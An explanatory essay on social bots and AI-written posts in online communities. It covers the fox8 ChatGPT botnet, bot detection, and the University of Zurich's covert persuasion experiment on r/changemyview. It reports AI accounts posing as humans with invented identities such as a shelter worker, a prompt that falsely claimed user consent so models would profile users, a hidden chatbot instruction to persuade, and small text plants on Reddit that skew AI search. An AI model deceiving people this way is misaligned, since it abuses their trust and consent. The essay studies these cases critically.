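In November 2011 the team tested whether lajello could also influence people. The account sent about 3,000 messages, each suggesting another member to add as a contact. Over the next 36 hours 361 users added somebody, and 52% of them followed lajello's suggestion. The paper treats 52% as the success rate, but that leaves out everyone who added nobody. About 188 people followed the suggestion, which is closer to 6% of the messages sent. The site's administrators then suspended the account and deleted its messages, so some recipients may never have seen them. People who had already written to lajello were more likely to follow its suggestion.

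The suggestions split the community. Within days, members founded a group called "Hands off lajello", which grew to 102 members, and a rival group of 72 that objected to its unrequested advice. The two sides were mostly separate circles of friends before the split. Many members believed that lajello was a person, and rumours that it was a robot spread only near the end. Some felt watched, although the program read only what any member could see.

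Bots on Facebook got more people to accept their friend requests by first befriending those people's friends. *The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) describes 102 bots that ran fake profiles for eight weeks. The bots first sent friend requests to 5,053 people chosen at random, and 19.3% accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those who had accepted, and 54.6% accepted. The rate reached about 80% when a bot and its target had many friends in common.

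A mutual friend seems to vouch for the bot, even though that friend may have accepted it without much thought. Some of the increase in acceptances probably occurs because people with many friends are more likely to be friends with any given user and, in the random sample, were also more likely to accept a stranger.

Facebook told The Register (2011) that it used software to spot fake accounts and suspicious friend requests, and that it limited how fast an account could act. During the experiment by Boshmaf and colleagues, it blocked only 20 of the bots, all with female profiles, after users had reported them as spam. The researchers saw no sign that Facebook had noticed an organised campaign.

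The same year, the Web Ecology Project held a contest for bots on Twitter. Three teams each entered a lead bot and competed for the attention of 500 users, many of them cat lovers, who did not know about the game. A bot earned one point when a target followed it and three whenever a target mentioned it. *Socialbots*, by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, includes the winners' account, and *When social bots attack*, by Wagner, Mitter and colleagues (2012), is an independent analysis of the data.

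| Lead bot | Follows | Mentions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JamesMTitus | 107 | 198 | 701 |
| ninjzz | 99 | 28 | 183 |
| sarahbalham | 119 | 17 | 170 |

In a contest between teams running Twitter bots, the quietest bot, sarahbalham, gained the most followers, but JamesMTitus won because it kept talking to people. James posed as a 24-year-old New Zealander who loved cats. It sent people random questions and answered their replies with stock phrases such as "right on baby!", and some of these conversations ran to half a dozen exchanges. The winners thought it helped that tweets are short and that James wasn't selling anything. One rival team set up an account to warn the targets that James behaved like a bot, but so many people then asked James whether this was true that it gained more points from the warnings than it lost.

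The score therefore measured attention, including suspicion. Of the 500 targets, 202 interacted with at least one bot, 87 of them on the second day. Wagner and colleagues suspect that some of these 87 had set their accounts to follow back automatically. Among those who responded later, the most susceptible used Twitter mainly for conversation and talked with many different people, like the members a community depends on to welcome newcomers.

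Twitter's defences were not much better than Facebook's. A later experiment used 120 bots, some of which wrote with a Markov chain, as Mark V. Shaney did. Twitter suspended 38 of the 120, but the bots still gained 4,999 follows from 1,952 accounts, according to MarTech's *Study Shows How Socialbots Can Infiltrate Twitter, Gain Followers & Influence*.

### fox8: a network that gave itself away

These bots could barely hold a conversation. An LLM removes that limit. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network of Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer found the network because its careless operator sometimes let the accounts post ChatGPT's refusals. When asked for something that OpenAI's rules forbade, such as a hateful reply, ChatGPT refused with a stock sentence containing the words "as an AI language model".

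Yang and Menczer searched about seven months of tweets for the phrase "as an AI language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. They checked 100 by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Among the rest, they noticed links to the same three websites, one of which, fox8.news, had a name close to a real news outlet's. They named the network "fox8" after that site and counted 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three.

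The accounts posted stolen selfies and mixed their own tweets with replies and retweets, as people do. Most promoted cryptocurrency. They also followed and replied to each other, which made them look more popular. Any two of them were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group that had also posted the phrase. Of the 1,205 tweets that gave them away, 81% were refusals of requests for harmful content. Requests for abuse are the most likely to produce a refusal, so this figure doesn't show that the network mostly wrote abuse. The accounts had 74 followers on average, and the study did not measure whether anyone believed them.

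### Hidden marketing on Reddit

A bot can now also write posts meant for other software to read. According to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), Reddit is one of the sources chatbots cite most often, because people are thought to speak frankly there. A planted recommendation may therefore reach people who have never visited the forum. Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell showed that as few as 13 words on a site like Reddit could change what AI research tools reported, according to 404 Media.

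Members also lose out. In 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy, so people with honest questions about peptides could no longer start a thread. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that the moderators blamed companies that were secretly posting there so that chatbots would repeat their claims. The moderators did not say how many of the posters were bots, and companies can also pay people to post.

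Reddit now uses LLMs to find such accounts, partly by checking new accounts for suspicious signs. It says it caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in early 2026, a figure that the Chinese financial news site 中财网 repeats in *Reddit用AI严打营销垃圾 每日捕获2.5万帖* (2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) adds that Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day. Reddit says it is catching more spam because its tools have improved, not because there is more spam. Outsiders cannot check this, since nobody knows how much spam Reddit misses.

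### What gives a bot away

Lara, the player who met Julia in a MUD, realised that Julia was a bot when it repeated its questions. Repetition was a good cue for spotting a program with a fixed stock of sentences, but an LLM can word its question differently each time. A posted refusal is better evidence, though about three in four uses of even that phrase came from people. Some readers look for long dashes and curly quotation marks, but word processors insert those in people's writing too.

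Examining a single account closely may not reveal that it is a bot. Yang and Menczer write that even experts could not easily identify the fox8 accounts as bots when they examined them one at a time. Members of r/changemyview argued with the Zurich researchers' bots for months without exposing them. The fox8 accounts stood out by their behaviour as a group, and the moderators of one forum see much less of what an account does elsewhere than the company that runs the platform.

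Detection software uses evidence from an account's behaviour, such as how often and how regularly it posts, from its network of whom it follows and who answers it, and from the text of its posts. Botometer, the tool that Li and colleagues used, combines all three, yet it rated almost every fox8 account as human. Its makers had trained it before ChatGPT came out, and the accounts behaved much like people.

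Platforms have also made it harder for outside researchers to get data on behaviour and networks, so detection relies more on the text of messages. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tried to improve text detectors by training them on more realistic examples. They had two LLMs write messages in the style of 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users, in 17 languages, and trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. They then tested these and older detectors on the fox8 accounts, which were not in any of the detectors' training data.

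The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | One message | All of an account's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (older, needs no training) | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det (older, trained on other AI text) | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| New detector based on the model mBERT | 0.72 | 0.99 |

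The scores are higher in the second column because averaging many messages cancels out some of the errors. With 20 messages from an account, the new detector reached about 0.97. But moderators often have to judge newcomers who have posted only once or twice, and the software performs worst on those accounts.

The result for whole accounts also comes from the fox8 data, which Yang and Menczer collected in 2023 from accounts that had exposed themselves. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore warn that their detectors may struggle with today's better bots. In their tests, text from the larger of the two LLMs was harder to detect. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), detectors that combine text with images, timing and interactions have gained up to nine percentage points on a standard test.

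### Why a good detector flags so many people

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of bots and people, but bots are a small minority in most communities. Suppose 5% of a forum's 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It flags 450 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 people, so slightly more than half of the flagged accounts belong to people. The next table applies the same detector to forums with more and fewer bots.

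| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flagged account is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Yang and Menczer ran into this problem with a detector they built on a text classifier that OpenAI offered at the time. They chose the cut-off that best separated the 1,140 fox8 accounts from 1,140 people. The detector then labelled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts (41%) as bots. They examined the 250 with the highest scores by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen". OpenAI later withdrew the classifier because it was unreliable.

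Li and colleagues counted an account as a bot only when two methods agreed. In the forum with 5% bots, a second check with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would reduce the 925 flagged accounts to 405 bots and about 24 people. Two checks of the same posts would clear fewer of the wrongly flagged people, because someone flagged by one check for a formal style will probably be flagged by the other. Trokhymovych and colleagues say nobody should use their detectors for automatic bans, and a person should review any punishment.

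### What suspicion costs

On Reddit, that person is usually a volunteer. Moderators handle more than half of the posts that break the rules there, according to 中财网. Reviewing the 925 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take the forum's moderators about 154 hours.

Sarah Gilbert studies online communities and helps moderate AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts answer questions about history. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) explains that her team used to spend its time judging expertise and now has to judge "humanity" too. The moderators have to work quickly because Reddit's ranking favours early answers. An AI can post an answer in seconds, while a historian may need hours, and by then the AI's answer may have most of the votes. The team already removed jokes and short replies for this reason and now removes AI-written answers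 as well.

AskHistorians does get bots, but Gilbert writes that when members accuse someone of being one, it is usually a real person who knows the subject. One of the accused was a famous historian who had taken part for years. Many others are people with disabilities or people who learned English as an additional language, especially in former Commonwealth countries. Gilbert does not say why, but one reason may be that the careful, formal English that schools teach resembles a chatbot's style.

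Accusers also tend not to distinguish between an account being a bot and a person using AI to write a post. Proof-of-personhood checks, which try to show that the account holder is human, would address only the first accusation. AskHistorians allows some uses of AI, so its moderators have to judge how somebody wrote an answer, often from the answer alone.

The team deletes public accusations, but it has also mistaken real people for bots and banned them. People can appeal, but Gilbert has watched some leave after moderators falsely accused them. This is one moderator's account, without figures, though she sees accusations that ordinary members don't, because her team removes them.

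Estimates of the amount of AI text online don't show how much suspicion is justified. Gilbert puts the share at around 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia and as much as 40% on LinkedIn. Such estimates often come from detection software, and a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would give a figure of 5% for a site with no AI text.

Yang and Menczer cite research suggesting that general warnings about bots may also strengthen people's existing biases. For example, a member who dislikes an opinion might be quicker to decide that a bot posted it.

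Moderators who act on a well-founded suspicion may face more suspicious accounts. In November 2026 a forum moderator wrote to the advice blog computer etiquette after removing a newcomer's post that seemed to be AI-written. The newcomer protested, and several new accounts soon appeared in support. They could have been bots, friends or the same person under other names. The blog's reply, *community forum moderation* (2026), recommended publishing a rule against bots and multiple accounts, deleting with confidence, admitting that there would be mistakes and letting people appeal. It did not recommend checking that every member was human, because a volunteer could not keep that up.

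## The secret AI experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum for debate, without telling anyone there. The team reported that no member suggested an AI had written the comments. The forum had 3.8 million members, according to Ho (2025) in The Washington Post, and its rules banned bots and undisclosed AI text.

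On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and others try to change it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the post, while replies further down may agree with it. If a comment shifts the poster's view, the poster replies with "!delta", named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for change. The researchers could therefore measure persuasion by counting deltas, without surveying anyone.

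### How the system wrote a comment

The team never published a full paper, but *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous extended abstract, describes the system. One of its examples is a post arguing that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. The system handled each post in six steps:

1. An LLM with web search threw out any post that needed knowledge from after December 2023, because the oldest model in the system knew nothing later.
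2. A program assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar in each.
3. In the personalised condition only, an LLM read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. LLMs drafted 16 replies.
5. Another LLM compared the drafts in pairs and eliminated the loser each time, so it took 15 comparisons to find a winner.
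6. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes and never less than 10.

The drafting models saw only the post in the generic condition, while in the personalised condition they also saw the guesses about the poster. Both used a mix of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that earned deltas, so that it would write like a successful member.

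The researchers said they checked every comment before posting it, but their instructions to the models included a false claim. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for guessing personal traits, which told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". None of the users had done so, and the team presumably added the claim because models sometimes refuse to profile strangers.

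### The reported results

The bots commented on 1,061 posts. The team dropped the posts that had since disappeared from the forum and analysed the remaining 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

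The team concluded that its bots were three to six times as persuasive as people. It also compared them with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised bots' average persuasion rate was higher than the rates of 99% of these members, and of 98% of the experts among them, who had at least 30 earlier deltas.

The most trustworthy comparison is among the three AI conditions, because the program assigned posts to them at random. Personalised comments did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, and the two intervals almost coincide. Guessing people's ethnicity and politics from their posting history, perhaps the most intrusive thing the bots did, brought no measurable benefit. Training a model on winning comments seems to have made the results worse, but that condition also didn't use the other two models, so the writing style may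 not be the cause.

### Why the announced totals give a lower rate

The totals announced when the experiment became public were 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7 deltas per 100 comments. That is less than half the rate in the two best conditions.

Both sets of figures can be right. If the three conditions were about the same size, the rates in the table mean that the 478 analysed comments earned about 70 deltas. The other 1,305 comments would then have earned about 67, a rate of 5%. The rate for the analysed comments would be nearly three times as high.

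The team wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running, so some of those other comments came too late to be included. Repeat comments in the same discussion account for very few of them, since the 1,532 comments later released came from 1,515 threads. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). If Reddit hid any of those accounts' comments, users could not have given them a delta.

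The most important difference is probably that the team dropped 583 deleted posts, 55% of the 1,061 in the abstract. People who delete their posts may have tired of the argument or never meant to have one, and they are less likely to award deltas, so leaving them out raises the bots' rate. If those posts had produced no deltas, the rate for all 1,061 would be 6.6%. Dropping them is fair only if the human figure also leaves out deleted posts, and the team did not report whether it does.

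At 7.7%, the bots' comments still did nearly three times as well as the average human comment, but the bots would rank as good regulars, well short of the forum's best members. The community-aligned bots, at 9.0%, beat 89% of members and 75% of experts, so a bot at 7.7% would rank somewhat lower.

### Was 2.7% the right human rate to compare with?

The human figure covers all direct replies to posts, and a reply counted as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the exchange that followed. It includes hasty one-line replies, whereas each bot comment was the best of 16 drafts. Choosing the best of 16 may fairly represent what AI can do, since drafting takes it so little effort.

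The comparison is also skewed because the human figure gives more weight to busy posts. Suppose one post gets 10 direct replies and another gets 90, and each poster gives one delta. The human rate is 2 in 100, or 2%. A bot exactly as persuasive as the average member then replies once to each post. Its chance of a delta is about 10% on the quiet post and 1.1% on the busy one, which averages 5.6%. The bot looks nearly three times as persuasive as people only because it spread its comments evenly.

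The team adjusted for how soon after the post each comment appeared, which may remove part of this effect, but it reported no comparison of bots and people on the same posts. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the study had no controls for trolls or other bots, so some of the users counted as persuaded may have been bots.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) makes a better comparison with humans than the Zurich experiment did. In its four experiments, a program randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader, and the AI was more persuasive than even the experts. The Zurich team was probably right that LLMs can out-argue most people, but its own data are weak evidence of how much better LLMs are.

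### What a delta measures

A delta is a public acknowledgement that posters award for many kinds of shift in their views. In the discussion about teachers' pay, the poster gave one to a member who had pointed out "factors that I previously ignored", but did not say that all teachers should earn the same after all. Nobody asked posters what they thought before the exchange or a month later.

The bots may also have earned deltas partly through the identities they claimed. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* published some of the comments. One account described being abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man," and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The research team said a human reviewer had approved all of these comments.

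In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) had an LLM label the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The LLM labeled 42.9% as claiming an identity for the writer, such as a profession, a nationality or having survived something. It labeled 46.1% as mentioning other people's identities, a measure called "identity targeting". In all, 67.2% of comments did at least one, and about 22% did both.

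The figure for targeting probably overstates how personal the comments were. For example, Jaidka and Ahmed count a comment about whether teenagers seek out mental health diagnoses as targeted because it mentions teenagers. They reviewed 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, but they checked these labels less thoroughly than their labels for biased reasoning. They found that the bots appealed to authority far more than people do, but they compared the bots with earlier studies of the forum, not with human comments from the same threads.

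Even allowing generously for error, hundreds of comments relied on invented personal experience. A member who changes their mind because a shelter worker has "seen firsthand" how an argument hurts victims is accepting testimony, so a delta for that comment reflects members' trust in each other and is little evidence of how well the AI reasons. The team did not assign invented identities at random, so the experiment cannot show how many deltas they added. The released comments also aren't labeled by experimental condition.

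### Covert argument outside a debate forum

The extended abstract warns that malicious operators could use such bots to sway public opinion. Success on r/changemyview is a poor guide to whether they could, because posters there have asked for an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't asked for it.

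The team recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use its own chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots received a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. For the next eight weeks, whenever a conversation touched on money, jobs or a similar subject, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against the user's view of the policy, at most once per conversation. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

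| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change in the last row is too small to tell apart from zero.

Part of the problem was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the team added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Four in ten participants never saw the policy mentioned. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those who saw the argument by dividing the overall effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in exposure. The result, 0.068, is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words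 per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded.

Participants half noticed, too. Those with the altered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

Participants in the chatbot study knew they were talking to an AI but did not know its aim, while posters on r/changemyview knew that replies were meant to change their views but not that an AI had written some of them. A bot on a debate forum also chooses which posts to answer, and its comments go to people who want to read them, much like the single open conversation. The covert chatbot is more like a bot that slips remarks about taxes into its advice in a gardening group, and this evidence suggests that such a bot would change few minds.

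This does not necessarily apply to every hidden campaign. Velez and colleagues tested a deliberately restrained instruction on one little-discussed policy. A chatbot is also a single voice, while an operator on a forum can run dozens of accounts that appear to agree with each other.

### From ethics review to the announcement

In April 2024 the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received a request to review a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The ethics committee called one of the project's four studies, which put LLM agents into online forums, "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not take it. The extended abstract nevertheless describes the study as approved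 by the committee. Alpert and Adams report that the team added the personalised arguments without seeking new approval.

On 17 March 2025 the researchers told the forum's moderators what they had done. They admitted breaking the rule against AI comments and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university. According to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, the moderators wanted the university to stop publication, discipline the researchers and apologise publicly.

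Before it responded, the university had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. It declined to block publication, saying it had no power to do so. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the university's reasoning that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks, including trauma, were minimal.

On 26 April, after more than a month of these exchanges, the moderators told members about the experiment. The announcement drew around 1,500 comments within days, many of them about trust. Gilbert, the AskHistorians moderator, asked whether people would still believe they were talking to other people and, if not, whether the forum could serve its purpose. Casey Fiesler, the critic of Meta's chatbot in support groups, called the experiment one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen.

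### Bans, legal demands and an unpublished paper

Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, wrote that the team's conduct was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Lee wrote that Reddit had not known about the experiment, so any accounts it had spotted earlier must have looked like ordinary fakes.

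The researchers then offered the community a "full and deeply felt apology", decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They also withdrew public access to the extended abstract, though Retraction Watch had already saved a copy. A university official confirmed to Retraction Watch that the formal warning had been issued. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments.

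It remained unclear who was accountable for the experiment. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so no Zurich researcher or student was involved while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the university's formal warning. Dominika Blonski, Zurich's data protection commissioner, was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation. She first had to decide whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

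### Could the team have done it with consent?

The researchers mainly defended the experiment as necessary. They wrote that telling people they were arguing with an AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that earlier experiments had relied on paid volunteers who knew they were being watched. The results of Velez and colleagues support the second point, since one conversation in a survey had ten times the effect of eight weeks of ordinary use.

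But the same study shows that researchers can get consent and still observe people in something close to everyday life. Its participants agreed at the start to take part, knowing they might see persuasive material but not on which subject or from whom. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also gave informed consent without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. Consent doesn't require revealing everything about a study, though it does make people warier and is harder to arrange on a public forum than on a site the researchers built.

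As an alternative, the moderators pointed to OpenAI's test of its models' persuasiveness, which used a downloaded copy of r/changemyview so that nobody on the forum had to argue with an AI. That method cannot show how a poster would have responded, which is what the Zurich team wanted to know.

Ethics committees sometimes waive consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne et al., 2025) lists the conditions in US regulations. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate. These rules did not bind the Swiss project, but the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst gives a similar list in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025). Hurst adds that the knowledge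 gained must justify the study's drawbacks, and that people must be able to withdraw their data once they learn of the study.

Minimal risk is the hardest requirement for the experiment to meet. Hurst defines it as the sort of risk people face in daily life, and thinks a study probably exceeds it when a bot poses as a trauma therapist. The researchers replied that they had read every comment and that none argued for a harmful position. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, doubted that this review had kept out unethical content, given what the bots had posted. A comment that takes a harmless position can still do harm, for instance if it leads someone who was abused to confide in a bot posing as a survivor.

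Hurst acknowledges that she might not have foreseen these personas either. The committee reviewed the plan months before the bots wrote their comments. The reviewer who read each comment was the last person who could have stopped a bot from posing as a rape victim on the forum.

Sen and colleagues compare such research with medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Doctors in those trials must use the lowest dose that will answer the question and consider the risk of infecting people outside the trial. By the first standard, the Zurich team could at least have instructed its bots not to invent personal histories. The second standard is harder to meet on a forum, where thousands may read a thread without posting. These readers don't appear in the data, and researchers have no list of them to contact afterwards.

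### Who can speak for a forum?

Most of the debate was about harm to individuals, but the moderators argued that the experiment had also harmed the community as a whole. Its members can debate usefully only if they believe they are talking to people with real views and experiences. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a cantonal research ethics commission in Switzerland, told Swissinfo that the team had not only deceived members but also wilfully broken the rules on which their trust was based.

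Hurst would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission as well as tell participants afterward. Researchers who want to study pupils ask the school first, and Hurst thinks moderators have the same kind of duty to protect their community. Moderators are volunteers whom most members never chose, so their consent cannot replace each member's own. But they know the rules and can refuse, and the r/changemyview moderators had helped with other studies when researchers asked in advance.

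They would probably have refused this one. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article argued that expecting a refusal is no excuse for not asking. The commenter, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that researchers could ask a community whether it would accept deceptive experiments in general, without revealing when one would take place. If most members said yes, a later study could keep its details secret with their permission.

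### Should the results have appeared?

The moderators wanted the results kept out of journals even after the experiment was over. In a statement reproduced in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*, they argued that publication would reward the team and encourage others, and that researchers "should have a disincentive to violating communities in this way". The university considered the insights worth more than the deterrent. Members had already borne whatever harm there was, and suppressing the paper would not undo it.

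*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement by advocates of independent research on technology companies, calls the experiment unethical but defends the need for public experiments. Independent researchers have their own reason to be angry, since a platform or forum that has been deceived may refuse later researchers who ask for permission.

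The moderators got only part of what they wanted. News outlets around the world reported the claim that AI is up to six times as persuasive as people, and the saved copy of the abstract is still available. The paper, which might have explained the deleted posts and the human baseline, never appeared, and the team is unlikely to settle either question because it has stopped using the data.

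## What changes when a bot says that it is a bot

The Zurich researchers never labeled their comments as a bot's, so nobody knows how many deltas a declared bot would have earned on r/changemyview. To measure a label's effect, researchers have to repeat the same act and randomly assign whether it comes from an apparent person or a declared bot. Few have done this inside a real community. The clearest case is an experiment with small gifts on Reddit.

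### Awards from a stranger and from a bot

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit awards, badges that appear under a post or comment, to see whether they made people more active and whether the giver mattered. Between April 2025 and January 2026 their software picked 2,442 recent contributions by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest subreddits, such as r/frugal and r/books. It assigned each at random to one of nine groups of about 270. One group got nothing. The other eight got an award worth a dollar, with a private message that gave one of four reasons:

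- *Logic*: "I like your clear reasoning and logic"
- *Emotion*: "I like your emotional tone and empathy"
- *Morality*: "I like your moral intuition and integrity"
- *Lottery*: "I give away awards and your post won today's lottery"

Each reason came from two accounts run by the same software. One opened with "Hi, Reddit stranger", and the other with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The praise was unrelated to what the recipient had written. Other users could see the badge but not who had given it.

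Recipients thanked the apparent person significantly more often than the bot. Fewer answered the apparent person's lottery message than the one about logic (p = 0.003) or morality (p = 0.038). The bot got too few replies to compare the reasons.

No award from either account made people more active over the next 12 hours than a control group that got nothing. The bot's lottery award seemed to make people less active, as its recipients made fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (p = 0.009) than the control group. Among those who wrote enough to measure, the tone was also less positive (p = 0.037). But Oda and colleagues report no significant difference in activity between the bot's lottery award and the same award from the apparent person, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the label.

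These p-values need some care because Oda and colleagues made many comparisons. Each p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the award had no effect, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant. The study compared eight kinds of award with no award on nine measures of what recipients wrote and how others responded, which makes 72 comparisons. If awards had no effect, about 3.6 of the 72 would still come out significant on average. The paper reports four, three of which are the lottery results. In the fourth, people whom the apparent person had praised for their morality got more votes afterwards (p = 0.048).

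The team had planned to use the Holm-Bonferroni method, which makes the cut-off stricter as the number of tests grows. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. For the eight comparisons of word counts alone, that cut-off is 0.00625, so even the p-value of 0.009 would not be significant. The team dropped the correction after finding null and negative effects, and says so in its paper.

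The three lottery results are also closer to one result than to three, since people who post less write fewer words. Recipients of the bot's lottery award were also less active than several of the other award groups, but this adds little evidence. If those 270 or so people happened to post little that evening, they would look inactive compared with any group.

The backfire is therefore a tentative result that should be tested on a new sample. The lack of an increase in activity is more reliable, because uncorrected tests make it easier to find an effect and none appeared. The study could still have missed a slight effect, and an earlier, larger Reddit experiment found that anonymous awards increased effort. The difference between thanks for logic and thanks for the lottery would remain significant even after correcting for all six possible pairs of reasons.

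People may thank a bot less because they discount whatever a machine does. Or they may judge people by their intentions and machines by their performance, and so see no kindness in a bot's compliment to acknowledge. People may also resent learning late that they have been dealing with a machine, but this can't explain the award results, because the bot said it was a bot in its first sentence.

### Do people discount machines?

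The best-known evidence that people treat a bot differently when told it is one comes from *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019). In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. About half played with a bot and the rest with a person. The researchers told some people in each group the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite.

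People who played with a bot cooperated in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for those who played with a person. The bot was better than people at rewarding cooperation and forgiving lapses. But people who believed that their partner was a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, which eliminated its advantage. The gap was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and lasted through the 50th, however well the bot behaved. Telling another 190 players beforehand that people do better if they treat the bot as human made no difference.

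Disclosure at first seemed to put LLMs at a disadvantage too. According to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), a 2024 study by Dvorak and colleagues found people less prosocial across a range of two-player games when they knew that the other player was GPT. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports more favourable results. In that study, 234 people played the prisoner's dilemma, most of them knowingly against an AI. Letting them chat with it before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and they cooperated with it no less than others did with a human partner. However, people tended to reciprocate a human partner's moves, while they tended to cooperate with the AI whatever it did.

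In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested how labeling a bot affects cooperation in groups of four. Three people and a bot each received 100 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by half before the four split it equally. Some groups saw the bot labeled as a human, and others saw it labeled as an AI. Among 236 players, the label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens, if at all. Contributions depended instead on how much the group had contributed in the previous round.

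Players saw only the group's total, though, so nobody could tell what the supposed AI had contributed. Mutzner and colleagues think this may be why the label had so little effect. Most forums, by contrast, show a name on every message.

### When a label tells people something new

A label can also make no difference because people already know they are talking to a bot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Only the on-screen notice varied between participants.

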